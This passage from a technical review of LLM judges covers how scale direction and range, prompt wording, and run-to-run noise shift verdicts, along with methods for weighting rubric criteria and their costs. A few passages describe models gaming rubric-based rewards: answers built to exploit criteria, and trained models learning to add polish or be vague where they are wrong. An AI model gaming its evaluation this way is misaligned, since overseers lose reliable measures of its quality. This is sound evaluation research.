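|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

Gemma almost always gives the same score in the repeat run, so the reversal accounts for most of its disagreement, whereas GPT-5.4 often changes its score even when nothing is reversed. Without the repeat run, the two models would look equally robust, at about 81 percent.

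Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal lowered agreement below the repeat level in 34 of the 35 pairings and made no difference in the other. The drop exceeded 2 points in 30 pairings, a margin that Kim and colleagues treat as large enough to matter in practice. The biggest drop was 33.3 points, for Gemma on a ten-point scale. The 122B version of Qwen3.5 had bigger drops than the 27B version on four of the five benchmarks, so a larger model is not necessarily less affected by reversal.

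These figures show how often scores changed but not by how much, because a one-point difference counts the same as a four-point one. The noise estimate also comes only from the normal scale. GPT-4o mini was slightly less consistent with itself on the reversed scale, but averaging the noise estimates from both scales reduced its drop only from 25.2 to 23.4 points on a subset of SummEval.

The reversal affected some criteria more than others. For six of the seven judges, the smallest drop was on consistency (whether the source text supports a summary's claims), and the largest was on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier on criteria they can check against something outside the answer. If so, renumbering a scale could make the coherence scores less reliable without affecting the consistency scores. Coherence would then have less influence on a weighted sum,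 even though its weight had not changed.

### Changing the range or adding negative numbers

Researchers routinely choose between scales of 1 to 5, 0 to 10 and −1 to 1. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) compared 16 such scales, which varied in their number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they allowed whole numbers or decimals, and whether they included negative numbers. Five models used the scales to rate the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments.

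To compare scales, the researchers rescaled each score to between 0 and 1 and divided that range into thirds. Changing one feature of the scale shifted scores by about 0.10 on average and moved roughly 20 percent of texts into a different third.

Rounding explains some of the movement. A comment that gets 0.3 on a fine scale has to move to 0 or 0.5 on a three-point scale with whole numbers. But rounding can't be the main reason that texts changed category, because switching between decimals and whole numbers moved 18 to 20 percent of them at every scale length, including 21 points. Noise may explain more. Jo and colleagues did not subtract run-to-run variation as Kim and colleagues did, and they ran two of the models at a temperature of 1.0 that their developers recommend and a third at the same setting. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word.)

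The largest effect was on toxicity, and it was probably not noise. On decimal scales with negative numbers, 47 to 52 percent of comments scored in the top third, compared with 12 to 22 percent on decimal scales without them. The models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" even when the scale went down to −5. If a mildly toxic comment gets a 2, its score converted to a 0-to-1 range is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10 but 0.7 on a scale from −5 to 5.

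Keeping the weights in a formula doesn't solve this problem. If toxicity has a weight of −10, the formula deducts 2 points in the first case and 7 in the second.

People react to negative numbers too. In a 1991 survey experiment cited by Jo and colleagues, respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. A more detailed rubric made little difference to the models, changing their average sensitivity to each feature of the scale by at most 0.007. Raising the reasoning level of three models from lowest to highest reduced the average shift by at most 0.016.

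Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found the same weakness in a larger group of models. They tested ten reasoning models with three prompts and four scales, and compared the ratings with human ones on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, a judge's mean rating differed from the human mean by 0.11 points, but changing only the scale could shift a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Without the scale from −3 to 3, the largest shift was 0.29 points. A user can therefore avoid much of this shift by starting the scale at zero or one when a quality ranges from absent to strong.

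### Steady accuracy and drifting strictness

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models mark answers as correct or incorrect. The answers were Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. The judges saw each question, the answer and the official solution. They tested each model with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 set-ups. The judges' accuracy across these set-ups averaged 96.5 percent and never fell below 92.7 percent.

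The researchers define leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency fell by 28.9 points from the shortest prompt to the longest, and differed by 56.1 points between the most and least lenient models. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows how many percentage points the judge's pass rate would be from the true one.

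| Set-up | Verdicts | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Leniency | Pass rate too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest prompt, all models | 12,000 | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% | 2.1 |
| Longest prompt, all models | 12,000 | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, all prompts | 3,600 | 94.1% | 208 | 6 | 97.2% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, all prompts | 3,600 | 95.6% | 65 | 93 | 41.1% | −0.8 |

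Accuracy can hold steady while strictness changes because accuracy depends on the sum of the two kinds of mistake, and the pass rate depends on the difference between them. With $FA$ wrong answers accepted and $FR$ right answers rejected out of $N$,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{FA + FR}{N}, \qquad \text{error in pass rate} = \frac{FA - FR}{N}$$

The longest prompt removed 81 mistakes of the first kind and added 150 of the second. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, and the overall pass rate became more accurate, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out.

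The leniency figures exaggerate the changes because they describe less than 6 percent of the verdicts in each row. The 28.9-point fall corresponds to a drop of 1.9 points in the pass rate. The difference between models is more serious, since judging the same answers with Gemini 3.7 Flash would give a pass rate 6.4 points higher than judging them with GPT-5.6 Terra. That gap could easily exceed the real difference between two chatbots. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also raise the possibility that Gemini favours answers from its own family.

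Some of the added strictness was intended. Under the longest prompt's veto rule, one critical error makes the whole answer incorrect, even if the final result looks plausible. A judge that became stricter with this prompt may simply have been following the rule.

The accuracy figures are also partly circular, because the researchers treated a verdict as correct when at least 90 percent of the set-ups agreed on it. This settled 553 of the 600 cases, and people decided the other 47. In those 47 cases, two set-ups that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent across all 600. The choice of model therefore matters most in close cases, where the weights are also most likely to decide the outcome.

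A judge can become stricter without changing its priorities. If it becomes stricter about every fault by the same amount, the better answer may still win. But the change matters if there is a pass mark or a veto rule, or if code adds up pass-or-fail verdicts and the judge has become stricter on only some criteria. Effective weights also differ between judges, so replacing the model can change both strictness and priorities.

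### Verdicts that depend on the criterion more than the answer

The wording of a criterion may influence the judge's verdict independently of the answer being judged. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B, decide whether answers met the criteria in HealthBench. They trained a classifier to predict those verdicts from the text of each criterion alone. It reached a balanced accuracy of 80 to 88 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

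This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. More answers lack an exact dose than lack a polite tone, so a classifier could learn to predict failure from the word "dose" in a criterion even if every verdict were right.

The researchers therefore changed the answers and kept the criteria fixed. Another model wrote one answer to meet each criterion and one to violate it, and people inspected the pairs. In the 493 usable pairs, the judge marked the criterion as met for 293 of the answers written to meet it and for 195 of those written to violate it. Meeting a criterion thus raised the average verdict by only (293 − 195)/493 = 0.20, where a perfect judge would give 1. In a weighted sum, a criterion with a weight of 10 would then affect the score as much as a perfectly judged criterion with a weight of 2. The true figure may be somewhat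 higher, because some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

Bagaria and colleagues also replaced each criterion with its opposite and kept the answers fixed. The judge's verdict reversed in only 16.8 percent of cases for one model's answers and 32.2 percent for another's. Most often, the judge marked both the original criterion and its opposite as unmet.

That can be correct, because an answer that doesn't mention doctors meets neither the criterion "recommends seeing a doctor" nor the criterion "advises against seeing a doctor". The experiment with rewritten answers is therefore better evidence that this judge responded weakly to what it read. Both experiments used the same small judge, so they don't show how common the problem is among current models.

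### One judge, ten runs

Even with the same model, prompt and answers, verdicts can change between runs. Users often try to prevent this by fixing the model version and setting the temperature to 0, which should make the model always choose the most probable next word. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) did both with four judges on one cloud platform and ran each evaluation ten times.

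| Judge | Verdicts that differ between two runs, Arena-Hard | Verdicts that differ between two runs, AlpacaEval 2 | Average score, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 7.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 8.33 |

In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares a model's answer with a fixed baseline answer. In MT-Bench, the judge scores single answers from 1 to 10.

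Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5 percent of the Arena-Hard comparisons. For the other 12.5 percent, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time, which makes the overall disagreement rate about 5 percent. Ayyagari suspects that small differences in how cloud servers group and process requests cause this, but did not test it.

Averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of the effect. No model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it across runs, and the top three models in Gemini's rankings stayed the same. Sonnet 4.5's rankings were less stable, and on Arena-Hard its top three differed in at least 51 percent of pairs of runs.

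Changing the judge affected the results more than rerunning the same judge. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. With Gemini as judge, 12 of them held in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run with every judge. Average MT-Bench scores for the same answers also differed by almost two points between judges. With a pass mark of 8, the average answer would pass with Gemini and fail with Sonnet 4.6.

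Haiku's verdicts hardly varied, but that doesn't necessarily make it a good judge. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be just as consistent.

### What the remedies fix

Repeated calls reduce noise and nothing else. If a judge's scores are off by a constant amount $b$ and vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent runs has an expected squared error of

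$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If a judge's bias $b$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its scores between runs are both 0.5 points, averaging ten runs lowers the mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.275, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.25. Similarly, if a judge gives style too much weight, averaging its scores reduces the random variation but doesn't correct the weight.

A fixed output format prevents missing verdicts from distorting the score, but has no direct effect on how the judge weighs what it finds. In an early test by Ayyagari, about 24 percent of one judge's replies contained no readable verdict, mostly because the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Requiring a set structure with a field for the verdict reduced this share to almost zero, but the judge's verdicts still changed between runs at about the same rate as before.

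Kim and colleagues found that averaging scores from the normal and reversed scales, which seems a more direct remedy, improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases and accuracy on pairs of answers in 17 of 21. But those comparisons were between two calls and one. When the researchers compared the method with two calls on the normal scale and with two on the reversed scale, it did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of 20 cases. Averaging would completely cancel the bias from the scale's direction only if the errors were equal and opposite, which nothing guarantees. It does spare users from choosing a direction.

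Combining different models can remove some bias, because a model that tends to rate high may offset one that tends to rate low. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks, averaging three judges that used different models reduced the average bias by 37 percent for sentiment and 35 percent for toxicity. Averaging three scales with a single model reduced toxicity bias by only 4.6 percent once the scale from −3 to 3 was excluded. A panel still weights errors by a blend of its members' priorities rather than by the weights in the prompt, and that blend changes whenever someone replaces a member.

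Repairing the rubric comes closest to changing the priorities themselves. One of the two repair methods in *PReMISE* keeps only the criteria on which the answers people preferred usually score higher. It drops length, for example, if people prefer the longer answer only about half the time, in effect giving length a weight of zero. This method raised the judges' accuracy in predicting human preferences from 65.0 to 68.6 percent.

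The other rewrites criteria that are easy to exploit. An attacking model writes answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and a second model checks whether they do. A third model then revises the criterion, for example by capping the score or stating what the judge must not reward. The share of attacks that earned a high score and violated the criterion's purpose fell from 46.4 to 36.0 percent. Agreement between judges hardly changed, going from 0.531 to 0.519, where 1 is perfect agreement. Roy and colleagues also found that no method of writing rubrics was best on every measure, and that judges can agree closely on a rubric that is easy to exploit.

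These repairs can make a rubric better suited to its purpose, but neither result shows that the judge would apply the repaired rubric the same way after a paraphrase or a change of model. Only code can guarantee a stable weight, and even then the verdicts the weight multiplies can shift with the scale, the wording and the model.

The practical alternative is to keep the whole set-up fixed and retest it after any change. A small set of answers with known faults would be enough to show whether the judge has become stricter or started to penalise different things. Users can't always avoid changing the judge. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study.

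## Choosing weights for a formula outside the judge

A weight in code stays the same when someone rewords the prompt or replaces the judge, but someone still has to choose it. In a hybrid, the weights can come from experts, a language model, or statistics of the judge's verdicts.

### Points set by experts

In HealthBench, each of the physicians' criteria is worth between −10 and +10 points. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), an evaluation of one medical assistant, code combines the points with the same formula as Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit, which limits each conversation's score to between 0 and 1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses the same points but limits only the average over all conversations. If one conversation scores −0.5 and another 0.7, the average is 0.35 under the first rule and 0.10 under the second. In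 *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, each criterion can also add or subtract up to 10 points.

In *MoReBench*, experts chose from only six weights between −3 and +3, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. The experts gave +2 to 46 percent of the 23,018 criteria and +3 to 33 percent. The weights of nearly four in five criteria therefore differ by a factor of at most 1.5, so most of the rubric counts almost equally in the formula.

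*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, has a much wider range of weights. Each of its 129 criteria has one of four importance levels, and each category of criteria has a fixed share of the total. When all the criteria apply, the accuracy of the final calculation counts for 10.36 percent of the score and the correct file extension for 0.08 percent. If a criterion doesn't apply to a task, its share goes to the others in its category. Because the category shares are fixed, a long list of minor criteria in one category doesn't reduce another category's weight.

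Some evaluators weight all criteria equally and vary the points by verdict. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) divides 100 points equally among the criteria for a quality. For three of its five qualities, an answer earns all of a criterion's points for meeting it, half for partly meeting it and none for an omission, and loses half for an error. One answer met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 35.7 (2.5/7 of the points). If the three omissions had been errors, it would have scored 14.3.

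Expert weights can also be wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with the votes of a five-member panel on whether each criterion was essential. Across the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, the average rank correlation between a criterion's weight and its number of votes was only 0.195, and it was negative in 10 rubrics.

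GPT-5.5 played every expert on the panel, so some of these disagreements may be the panel's mistakes. Each criterion also has only six possible totals with five votes, so a slightly negative correlation may mean little.

Aich and colleagues also measure "failure score retention", the highest score an answer can get if it fails exactly one criterion that most of the panel called essential and meets all the others. If all the weights are positive and add up to 1, this score equals 1 minus the smallest weight among the essential criteria. The average over 60 rubrics was 0.95. Long rubrics tend to produce high values, since each of 20 equally weighted criteria is worth only 5 percent of the score. A designer who wants one failure to make an answer fail overall therefore needs a veto rule or much more unequal weights.

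Sometimes the experts' weights exist but nobody has published them. Rao and Callison-Burch recovered the weights for four university chemistry questions by regressing teaching assistants' scores on their verdicts for each criterion. The weights were close to whole numbers, and for three of the questions they explained at least 98.5 percent of the variation in scores, so the assistants had evidently been adding up points.

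### Comparing criteria in pairs

Experts are expensive, so many developers ask a language model for the weights. The model can give each criterion a number, or a label that code converts to a number, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Yang and colleagues object that this requires the model to judge the whole rubric at once, and they cite research in which models rated texts inconsistently. In their alternative, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), published in October 2026, the model only decides which of two criteria matters more.

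1. The weighting model reads the user's question, the full rubric and two criteria from it. It picks the more important one or answers "neutral". It never sees the answers that the judge will score.
2. It compares the same two criteria again in the opposite order. A preference counts only if both comparisons agree.
3. Code enters the result in a matrix. The entry $a_{ij}$ is a fixed ratio $\alpha$ if criterion $i$ beat criterion $j$, $1/\alpha$ if it lost, and 1 if neither won.
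4. Code calculates the weights from the matrix.
5. Code checks whether the comparisons contradict one another. If they do so too strongly, the model repeats them.

For the fourth step, ICW uses the principal eigenvector, a method that Thomas Saaty published in 1977. This is the list of positive weights $w$ that the matrix only rescales:

$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Suppose the first of three criteria beats the other two, which are equally important, and the ratio $\alpha$ is 2. Then

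$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.25 \\ 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the first row by the weights gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, and each of the other rows gives 0.75. Each result is three times the corresponding weight, so $\lambda_{\max}$ is 3. The weights match every comparison exactly, since 0.5 is twice 0.25.

With these weights, the correct but plain answer A from the first section ties with the wrong but polished answer B, at 0.5 each. A ratio of 3 produces the weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and A wins. The comparisons determine which criterion ranks first, but a person still chooses the ratio. In general, at a ratio of $\alpha$, one criterion that beats $n$ equally minor ones gets a weight of $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$. At a ratio of 2, three minor criteria together outweigh the main one.

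The consistency check uses the fact that $\lambda_{\max}$ equals the number of criteria, $K$, when the weights reproduce every comparison, and is larger otherwise:

$$\text{CI} = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - K}{K - 1}$$

Suppose the first criterion beats the second, the second beats the third, and the first beats the third, with each win entered in the matrix as a ratio of 2. The first two results imply that the first criterion is worth four times the third, but the matrix entry for that pair is only 2. The consistency index (CI) is 0.027, which is harmless, and the weights, about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, keep the right order. If the third criterion beats the first instead, the comparisons form a circle, the CI rises to 0.25, and the three weights are equal.

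Larger matrices tend to have a higher index, so ICW divides the index by the average for random matrices of the same size. If the result exceeds a threshold, the model is shown its earlier choices and reasons and repeats all the comparisons. Code keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent. Repeating the comparisons can remove contradictions, but a model whose priorities are bad but consistent passes the check the first time.

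Each round takes $K(K-1)$ comparisons, or 90 for a rubric with ten criteria, and the resulting weights apply to every answer to that question. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) applies Saaty's method to ten criteria for cybersecurity training environments, and a panel of simulated experts fills in the matrix.

### How much the comparisons help

Yang and colleagues tested ICW on six sets of answer pairs with known preferences. Every method used the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed. GPT-4.1 supplied the weights for methods that needed a language model, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite checked the answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, with half credit for a tie.

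| Benchmark | Equal weights | Numbers from a model | Importance levels from a model | Correction for overlap | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
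| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

Asking for numbers directly gained only 0.2 points on average and did worse than equal weights on the two chat benchmarks. Importance levels did better, perhaps because a model can sort criteria into a few groups more reliably than it can choose between a weight of 0.15 and 0.20. ICW had the best result on every benchmark, with an average gain of 2.6 points over equal weights.

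That margin may be somewhat inflated, because Yang and colleagues chose two of ICW's settings, the ratio and the consistency threshold, separately for each benchmark. The ratio probably contributed little to the gain, since accuracy changed little once the ratio reached 2. Lower thresholds, which trigger more repeat comparisons, generally helped.

Comparing criteria in pairs doesn't by itself explain the gain, either. MAPLE, an earlier method that also compares pairs but doesn't check consistency, averaged about 1 point above equal weights, a smaller gain than the importance levels gave. When Yang and colleagues had the model compare all the pairs in a single reply, accuracy fell on every benchmark, and on two it fell below the accuracy of equal weights.

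ICW's prompt also includes rules for the weighting model that a criterion tied to an explicit request outranks one about general quality, and that a duplicate criterion matters less than a specific, unique one. The largest gain, 4.2 points, came on the benchmark for precise instructions, where the first rule should help most. A fair test of the pairwise format would give the same rules to a model that assigns numerical weights directly.

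The gains mostly held with other models. ICW beat equal weights in 29 of the 30 combinations of five judges and six benchmarks. The exception was ResearchQA with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, where accuracy fell from 58.3 to 58.0 percent.

Yang and colleagues also used the weighted scores as rewards to train three small models on real users' prompts. The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat the reference answers in AlpacaEval 2.0, after an adjustment for length.

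| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Numbers averaged over several replies | Correction for overlap | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 22.7 | 20.4 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.1 | 45.8 | 46.4 |

ICW was also best on Arena-Hard for all three models, but on a third benchmark the smallest model did slightly better with averaged numbers. GPT-4.1 supplied the weights and judged the trained models, so some of ICW's advantage over equal weights may come from training a model to suit GPT-4.1's priorities. This wouldn't explain ICW's lead over the averaged numbers, which also came from GPT-4.1.

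### Weights calculated from the verdicts

The correction for overlap in these tables lowers the weights of criteria that tend to be met or missed together in the judge's verdicts on a sample of answers. It doesn't use the importance of the criteria. In the case about longer opening hours, three criteria rewarded the same recommendation, and this method would reduce their combined influence. It gained 1.7 points on average over equal weights, about two thirds of ICW's gain, so much of the harm from equal weights may come from counting the same thing repeatedly. But verdicts on correctness and completeness can also correlate because better models do better at both, and the method would then lower the weights of both criteria even though they measure distinct qualities.

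Another approach gives less weight to verdicts that the judge is unsure about. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks the judge about each criterion in six wordings. The majority answer becomes the verdict, and the split shows how stable it is. If four wordings produce "met" (1) and two produce "not met" (0), the average is 0.67, which is 0.33 away from the verdict of 1.

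To turn that distance $s$ into a weight, they use about 2,000 verdicts with known correct labels. For each one, they calculate the distance $s_i$ between the average and the correct label. The new verdict's weight, before code rescales the weights to add up to 1, is

$$\tilde{w} = \frac{1 + \text{number of labelled verdicts with } s_i \ge s}{N + 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled verdicts. A unanimous verdict has a distance of 0 and gets a weight of 1. If 199 of 1,999 labelled verdicts were off by at least 0.33, the four-to-two verdict gets 200/2,000 = 0.1. This is called conformal weighting, after the statistical method behind it. If new cases resemble the labelled ones, the chance that a verdict is correct and still gets a weight of 0.1 or less is at most 10 percent.

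The next table shows accuracy averaged over five sets of answer pairs. The middle column separates the benefit of asking six times from that of the weights.

| Judge | One wording, equal weights | Six wordings, equal weights | Six wordings, conformal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.7 | 72.5 | 77.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.1 | 73.2 | 76.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 76.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the weights. Models trained on these scores also improved, including on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where a judge's preferences don't affect the result. Qwen3 8B scored 65.7 percent after training with conformal weights and 55.1 percent with equal weights. However, the equal-weight training used a single wording, so the voting may explain part of that difference.

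These weights measure how stable a verdict is, not how much the criterion matters. A judge can easily check whether an answer has a heading but may be unsure whether a diagnosis is right, so the heading would count for more than the diagnosis. The weights also change from answer to answer, which can reward vagueness. Suppose an answer clearly meets two criteria and clearly fails a third. It scores 2/3 = 0.67. If the failure is unclear and the judge votes four to two that the third criterion is not met, that criterion's weight falls to about 0.1 and the answer scores 2/2.1 = 0.95. A model in training might learn to be vague where it is wrong. Multiplying each conformal weight by a separate importance weight would help with the first problem but not the second.

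### When the weights hardly matter

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that a sum with equal weights often predicts outcomes about as well as one with carefully fitted weights, because fitted weights absorb some of the noise in the sample. His argument assumes that someone has chosen relevant criteria, knows whether each counts for or against, and has put them on a common scale.

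A small example shows why weights can make so little difference. Three yes-or-no criteria allow eight possible sets of verdicts, which form 28 pairs. Changing the weights from equal to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 breaks four ties, reverses the order of one pair, and leaves the other 23 unchanged. In the reversed pair, one answer meets only the first criterion and the other meets only the second and third.

How often such conflicts occur depends on how the criteria go together. If $K$ criteria vary equally and every two have a correlation of $r$, the correlation between the equal-weight score and a score with weights $w_k$ is

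$$\sqrt{\frac{r + (1-r)/K}{r + (1-r)\sum_k w_k^2}}$$

For the weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, this gives:

| Correlation between criteria | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.87 |
| −0.4 | 0.56 |

Tripling the weight of one criterion barely changes the scores when answers that do well on one criterion tend to do well on all of them, but it can change the scores greatly when doing better on one criterion means doing worse on another.

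In *From Structure to Validity*, no weighting scheme was consistently better than the others. With a plain weighted sum, two judges ranked 73.2 and 73.0 percent of answer pairs correctly. The figures were 72.2 and 73.3 percent with a correction for overlap, and 72.6 and 71.3 percent with the weights organised in a hierarchy of criteria.

This is compatible with the results for ICW, because that study did not test equal weights. Its plain sum already used importance scores from 1 to 5, assigned by a language model. As in that study, importance levels and the correction for overlap are nearly tied in Yang and colleagues' table, at 1.5 and 1.7 points above equal weights. Distinguishing major from minor criteria seems to help a little, but refining the distinction further often doesn't. Results also levelled off in the sweep of major-error weights for translation.

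Wrong verdicts also limit how much weights can improve scores. In *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026) asked 84 thesis supervisors to divide 100 percent among the criteria for each chapter. The supervisors' weights differed from an AI grading system's defaults by 4.3 percentage points on average, and by 16 for one criterion. Yet using them in the system reduced the average gap between its chapter scores and human grades for 80 theses only from 11.18 to 11.16 percent. Separate weights for four types of degree lowered the gap to 10.85 percent, a change well within chance. Pairs of human graders differed by only 4.44 percent.

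Even in the introduction, where the two sets of weights differed most, the gap fell only from 9.94 to 9.76 percent. If a system scores every criterion in a chapter ten points too low, every weighted average is ten points too low as well. Better weights can help only if the errors differ between criteria, or if the main problem is the balance between criteria. The gains from refitted weights in *JudgeProfile* show that this sometimes happens.

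### When the weights decide the result

Weights matter most when they are very unequal and the things being compared have different strengths. Two rankings of countries illustrate this, although neither involves an LLM judge. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) rates countries' preparedness for possible artificial sentience in six categories, the heaviest of which count for 20 percent each. Equal weights of 16.7 percent produced almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.995. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) gives one component a weight of 0.6 and another 0.1, and switching to equal weights moved a handful of countries significantly.

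In both indices, changing the rule for combining scores had a larger effect than making the weights equal. A geometric average multiplies the category scores instead of adding them, so one very low score pulls down the whole result, like a mild veto. If a single failure should decide a rubric's result, the choice between a sum and a veto may therefore matter more than the exact weights.

Weights that are good enough for ranking finished answers may fail as a training reward. Even if correctness and polish go together in a test set, a model rewarded for polish can learn to add it without becoming more correct. Training can then make polished but incorrect answers more common than they were in the test set.

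A designer can find out which weights matter before asking experts to settle them. *CAPE* (2026), a system for ranking software vulnerabilities, used a method that would work just as well for a rubric. Its developers lowered and raised each weight by half, one at a time, rescaled the others, and checked how much the ranking changed. In the typical case it hardly changed. But halving either the weight for how easily attackers can exploit a flaw or the weight for how central the affected system is noticeably changed the order in more than a third of the 30 cases. If the verdicts are saved, the same check on a rubric needs no further calls to the judge, and experts can then focus on the few weights that change the ranking.

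## Cost and use across different tasks

Xie and colleagues object that formula weights limit scale and generality. Three things are relevant to that claim: the resources needed to set up a new task, to score each answer, and to check that the scores are right. Moving the weights from code to a prompt affects each differently.

### Scoring 1,000 answers

If a judge scores 1,000 answers to one question using a rubric with ten criteria, overall scoring takes 1,000 model calls, while a separate verdict on each criterion takes 10,000. Setting weights by pairwise comparison adds a one-time total of 90 calls.

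Making ten times as many calls costs less than ten times as much, because each call is shorter. Lail and Markham list GPT-5.4's 2026 price as $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Suppose the instructions and question take 300 tokens, each answer takes 500 and each criterion takes 40. Suppose also that the judge outputs 200 tokens for an overall score and 100 for each separate verdict or comparison.

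| Method | Calls | Input tokens per call | Output tokens per call | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 | $6 |
| Ten verdicts in one reply | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | $18 |
| One verdict per call | 10,000 | 840 | 100 | $36 |
| Pairwise weights | 90 | 780 | 100 | $0.31 |

Multiplying the verdicts by weights in code costs almost nothing. The $30 difference between the first and third rows pays for ten separate checks of every answer, and a user who wanted those checks would pay for them whether the weights were in the prompt or the formula. Asking for all ten verdicts in one reply halves the cost, though judges can be less accurate when they assess several criteria in one call.

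Pairwise weights are cheap here only because all the answers respond to the same question. If each of the 1,000 answers had its own question and rubric, the comparisons would take 90,000 calls and cost about $310, more than eight times as much as the verdicts. A prompt that lets the judge decide how important each criterion is would then save money, as would a single call that asks a model to label each criterion as major or minor.

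Weights in code are cheaper to change because the code can reuse the saved verdicts, while changing the weights in a prompt means scoring all the answers again for another $6. The two methods have the same total cost after six sets of weights, and separate verdicts are cheaper from the seventh on.

The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice between separate verdicts and overall scores. With GPT-5.4 nano, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens, the 10,000 separate verdicts would cost about $3, half as much as 1,000 overall scores from GPT-5.4. Lail and Markham found that averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini, with a category-specific sentence in the prompt, was as accurate as averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4, at about a quarter of the cost.

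A traditional metric is still much faster to run. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu et al., 2024) gives times of about 0.015 seconds per medical report for ROUGE and 3.75 seconds for its own language model on one graphics processor. For 1,000 reports, ROUGE would take about 15 seconds and the language model about an hour, or 18 minutes if it processes several reports at once.

### Checking the scores

Human grading costs much more than grading by an LLM judge. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives rough figures from earlier studies of $1,000 or more for 1,000 human evaluations and $10 to $50 for 1,000 LLM evaluations. At $1 per evaluation, having three people grade 200 answers costs $600, about 17 times as much as the most expensive method in the table, and doctors or lawyers would charge more.

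Putting the weights in the prompt may slightly reduce this labeling work, but it doesn't remove it. People can check an overall score by giving one grade per answer, while checking ten verdicts takes ten labels. But if the overall scores turn out to be wrong, the grades don't show whether the judge missed the errors or weighed them badly, and somebody then has to collect the labels for the verdicts anyway.

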